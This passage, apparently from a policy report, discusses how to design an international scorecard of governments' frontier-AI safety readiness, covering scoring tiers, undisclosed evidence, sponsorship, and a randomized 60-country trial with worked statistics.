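Grouping countries into tiers avoids false precision within each tier, but countries near a boundary can still change tier for trivial reasons. OpenAI, for example, dropped a grade in the Future of Life Institute's index when its score fell by 0.03 points. Basing tiers on conditions such as "has published a test report" instead of point totals makes this less likely.

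Sorting countries into tiers can also embarrass governments, even without a ranking. The European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, added the labels "leaders" and "slackers" to its 2012 scorecard. Representatives of some of the "slackers" called to dispute the results, according to *Rank Has Its Privileges* (Cooley and Snyder, 2015), an essay on international ratings. The calls show that they had noticed the labels, but not that they were trying to improve.

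It is probably best to give each country a tier on each indicator and no overall score. Journalists would have no overall ranking to report, but the publisher could give them a striking count instead, such as how many of 60 governments have ever stopped or delayed the release of an AI model.

### Scoring what governments keep secret

Public documents are the cheapest source of evidence, and AI is making them cheaper to use. Rost (2026), in *The Sentience Readiness Index*, used language models to help score 31 jurisdictions on how prepared they are for the possibility that AI systems could have feelings. Experts reviewed the scores, and Rost describes the index as preliminary. Cheaper scoring would let a publisher cover more countries and repeat the assessment more often. But language model scores based only on a government's publications would miss anything the government left out of them.

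Gaps in the evidence are unlikely to be random. The OECD handbook gives the example of a survey in which people with high incomes are less likely to report them. No statistical test can show whether data are missing for this kind of reason, and most methods for filling gaps assume that they aren't. A government with a weak testing programme has a similar reason to say little about it. Scoring every gap as zero would treat secrecy as proof of failure, while estimating the missing score from similar countries would reward a government for hiding bad news. Publishing "not disclosed" as a separate result would be more accurate.

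Nuclear security is an extreme case, because a government that published its guards' positions would help thieves. NTI, the non-profit that co-founded the pandemic preparedness index, has nevertheless scored countries on nuclear security since 2012. Its Nuclear Security Index assesses how well countries protect highly enriched uranium and plutonium from theft, and nuclear facilities from sabotage, according to NTI's *Falling Short in a Dangerous World* (2023). The researchers use laws, regulators' websites, academic reports, news articles and interviews with experts, so they can check whether a regulation requires guards without learning where the guards stand.

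NTI then asks governments to check the data. For the fourth edition, governments had six to eight weeks to correct mistakes and explain the wording of their regulations. In 2023, 26 of the 49 countries and areas with weapons-usable materials or nuclear facilities took part, according to NTI. An AI scorecard could use the same process and show which governments had checked their results, so readers would know which results had weaker evidence.

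This approach would work for rules on protecting AI models from theft, but it wouldn't show whether the protection works. To test that, a government could let an outside team with security clearance try to break in. The scorecard would record only whether the test took place, who ran it and whether the government fixed the weaknesses the team found.

Self-reports cost little too, but many governments overrated themselves when they reported their epidemic readiness to the WHO. Expert visits produce much better evidence but cost much more. A WHO visit takes eight to 12 experts, each working for a week. At that rate, visiting 60 countries would take 480 to 720 expert-weeks, or roughly 10 to 15 years of one person's work. Few people can judge whether a test of a frontier model is any good, and governments and companies already compete to hire them.

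A reasonable compromise is to score every country from public documents, let governments correct errors, and offer visits to those that want them. Findings from the visits should stay out of the score so that officials can speak frankly.

### Laws and proof that officials use them

Laws are easier to score than enforcement, but laws and institutions no longer distinguish countries very well. The World Internet Conference found that most of the 24 countries it assessed were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical safety, verification and accountability. A scorecard that mainly counted institutions would therefore give many governments good marks for work they have already done.

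One solution is to score each rule together with evidence of its use, as the same assessment does for its higher tiers. A country that has had no serious incident could run an exercise in which a developer reports a simulated failure. It could then publish how long officials took to reply, whom they told and what they decided.

Exercises would also help to check the scorecard. Readiness scores for epidemics did not reliably predict how countries fared in the COVID-19 pandemic, and an AI scorecard's publisher shouldn't wait for a disaster to find out whether its scores predict how well countries respond. If high-scoring countries responded no faster in exercises than low-scoring ones, the publisher would need to change the indicators.

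A low-scoring country also needs to know where to start. The OECD handbook notes that combining scores with a geometric mean gives countries more reason to work on their weakest areas than adding the scores does. Separate tiers could guide countries more directly if the publisher named the one missing condition that would reduce risk most. The publisher should explain this judgement about risk so that governments can challenge it.

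### Countries that build frontier AI and countries that import it

A single standard for every country is simple, but much of it would be irrelevant to most of them. A country without a frontier developer has no frontier models to protect from theft, but it needs to know whether the AI systems its hospitals buy are safe and what to do if one fails.

NTI deals with a similar difference between countries by using separate rankings. It ranks the 22 countries with at least a kilogram of weapons-usable nuclear material on how they secure it, and 154 other countries on how they support global efforts against theft.

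AI has no standard unit of measurement. The World Internet Conference defines frontier AI by its capabilities, with no fixed threshold for computing power. This definition is sensible for research, but it might leave a government unsure in advance which standard it would face. The publisher could solve this by releasing a yearly list of the models it considers frontier and applying the stricter standard to the countries where their developers are based. Both standards should include incident reporting, because a country that only uses AI may discover a fault that the developer missed.

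The publisher should also separate a country's exposure to risk from how well it manages that risk. In NTI's first edition, the United States tied with Belgium for 13th of 32 countries, but would have come second if it had fewer nuclear sites, according to Security Magazine's *Report Ranks Countries on Nuclear Security* (2012). NTI had some reason to count the sites, since a government can close them. But a similar rule for AI would reward a country for having no AI companies. The scorecard should instead list the number of frontier developers beside the grades, as context.

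### Examples and contacts

Worked examples would make the scores much more useful to officials, though publishing the scores alone would be cheaper. An example of incident reporting would include the form that companies fill in, the number of staff who read the reports, the yearly cost and what went wrong at first. It would also name an official whom other governments could contact, as the OECD's AI Policy Toolkit does where appropriate.

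The officials whose advice would be most useful to other governments may not want the extra work of answering their questions. The publisher could require countries to answer them as one condition of reaching the top tier. This would work better with tiers than with a ranking.

Meetings can also help. The International Budget Partnership, which scores governments on budget transparency, holds regional conferences when it publishes its results. Cooley and Snyder report that the Partnership encourages finance ministers from neighbouring countries to compare their performance. A ministry is more likely to borrow a method from a neighbour with a similar legal system and budget than from the United States.

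The scorecard's designers should also state how strong the evidence is for the practice in each example, so that officials don't copy a practice just because a high-scoring country uses it.

### Who could publish it

Cooley and Snyder argue that ratings reflect the values and interests of the organisations that make them. The WHO's 2000 ranking of health systems, for example, gave equal weight to fair access and responsiveness, although France and the United States had deliberately chosen different priorities. Many raters also campaign on the subject they grade, advise governments on it and use the ratings to promote themselves.

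A publisher also decides which problems a score leaves out. Transparency International, a campaigning group, lowered China from 80th to 100th place in its 2014 corruption index, and China's foreign ministry questioned whether the index was objective. Cooley and Snyder point out that the index covers bribery within a country but not the foreign banks and companies that help corrupt officials hide money. An AI scorecard could have a similar flaw if it gave a country that imports AI a low grade for risks created by a foreign developer the country cannot control.

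They propose narrower indices based on proven causes. Narrowing the index is good advice, but requiring proven causes would leave an AI safety scorecard almost empty, because researchers have proved very little about which government policies prevent harm from frontier AI. A publisher can still include a plausible practice, as long as it explains why it expects the practice to help.

Governments can also easily avoid the substance of a bad score by attacking its publisher. After NTI defended its nuclear ranking by pointing to the experts behind it, *The Problems with the NTI Ranking on Nuclear Security*, from the Indian defence think tank IDSA, replied that a well-known name did not make a study objective.

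The rivalry between the United States and China makes it especially hard to find a publisher that both would accept. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the two countries as moving further apart. Yi Zeng in Beijing and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh in Cambridge led the World Internet Conference assessment together, so researchers from China and the West can still agree on a method. But the assessment's contributors included staff from Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Tencent, and a government with low grades could object to their role.

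A group of governments that already agrees on what to measure might be a better sponsor. On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for tighter control of frontier AI. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they want companies to test models before release and give qualified outside experts enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to agree on common standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure every region has access to trusted evaluation. They also asked United Nations members to consider a new body to set standards and verify compliance.

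These requests could easily become indicators. The signatories, which include Germany, Canada, Norway and Singapore, would find it hard to dismiss a scorecard that measured what they themselves had asked for. But the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign. If the signatories graded those countries, their governments could dismiss the result as the work of a rival group. The signatories would do better to grade themselves first and invite others to join. They could do this during Britain's coming G20 presidency, when, according to Stanciuc, Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to broker a global AI agreement.

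A United Nations body would include the United States and China, but its members could weaken any indicator that might embarrass them. Probably the most credible arrangement is for several governments to fund the scorecard and for independent researchers from many countries, including China and the United States, to decide the scores. The funding should be committed for several years so that no sponsor can threaten to withdraw it over one bad grade. To guard against manipulation like that which ended the World Bank's Doing Business report, the researchers should also publish every change made to an answer after the first review, with the reason and the name of whoever asked for it.

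### A trial with 60 countries

With most older scorecards, nobody knows what governments would have done without a score. The publisher of a new scorecard could find out at little extra cost, since it probably couldn't score every country in its first year. For example, it could choose 60 countries and draw lots to pick 30 whose scores it publishes now, then publish the other 30 two years later. Because chance decides which countries go first, the second group's behavior during those two years shows roughly what the first group would have done without scores.

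Just before the second group gets its scores, researchers count the countries that have a channel for reporting AI incidents. Say they find one in 14 of the 30 scored countries (47 per cent) and 11 of the 30 unscored ones (37 per cent). The estimated effect is 10 points. The standard error, which measures how much such an estimate would typically vary by chance, is:

standard error = √[(0.47 × 0.53) ÷ 30 + (0.37 × 0.63) ÷ 30] ≈ 0.13, or 13 points

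The 95 per cent range extends about two standard errors on each side of the estimate, from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 35. The result would be consistent with a useful scorecard, a useless one or a mildly harmful one. If the true effect were 10 points, a trial of this size would detect it only about one time in eight. The researchers would need almost 380 countries in each group to detect it four times in five, but the world has fewer than 200.

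More indicators would help. The researchers could check 20 practices in each country and compare the average share adopted by countries in each group. This works best if the practices are fairly independent, because if countries that have one practice usually have the rest, the other 19 indicators add little information.

Repeated measurement also helps. If the researchers examine all 60 countries before drawing lots, they can adjust for each country's starting point. A country that starts with 15 of the 20 practices will probably still have a high number two years later, whether or not anyone scores it.

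The table shows the gain, assuming a correlation of 0.3 between practices and of 0.8 between a country's first and last averages.

| What researchers compare | Standard error | 95% range if the estimate is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| One practice, measured once | 13 points | −15 to 35 |
| Average of 20 practices, measured once | 7 points | −4 to 24 |
| Average of 20 practices, allowing for the starting level | 4 points | 1 to 19 |

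With both improvements, the trial could just about detect an average rise in adoption of 10 points across all 20 practices. The researchers should choose the practices before the draw, so that they can't later pick the ones that happened to improve. They should also keep measuring for as long as they can before scoring the second group, since downgrades in the American trafficking report took more than a year to have a clear effect on legislation.

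How the researchers collect evidence could still bias the result. Governments with scores may publish more documents, which would make them appear to have adopted more practices even if they hadn't. The researchers could test some practices directly, for example by sending every reporting channel the same genuine question and recording whether anyone answers. They should also avoid asking unscored governments to check their data, because the request might prompt a ministry to act.

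A trial like this can't include the countries that matter most for frontier AI. Few readers would take a scorecard seriously if it left out the United States or China for two years because of a random draw, so the publisher would have to score the main developers' countries from the start. The trial would then measure the scorecard's effect only on the other countries, which might respond quite differently.

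### Tracing who copied whom

If the scorecard leads a country to adopt an incident form and an unscored neighbour copies it, the difference between scored and unscored countries shrinks, and the trial would underestimate the scorecard's effect. Researchers can look for this copying by comparing unscored countries that have many scored neighbours with similar ones that have few, since the draw also decides how many of a country's neighbours get scores.

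Researchers could also make copying easier to trace. The publisher might prepare two versions of its example incident form that collect the same information but differ in question order and the names of the severity levels. It would randomly assign one version to each scored country. If an unscored country later adopted a form with the same order and names as one version, the form probably came from the group of countries that received that version. This could work even with few countries, because two ministries are unlikely to invent the same details independently.

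A copied form doesn't show that officials learned anything. Researchers would need to interview the officials and read earlier drafts to find out where the idea came from, which alternatives the officials considered and what evidence they had that it worked.
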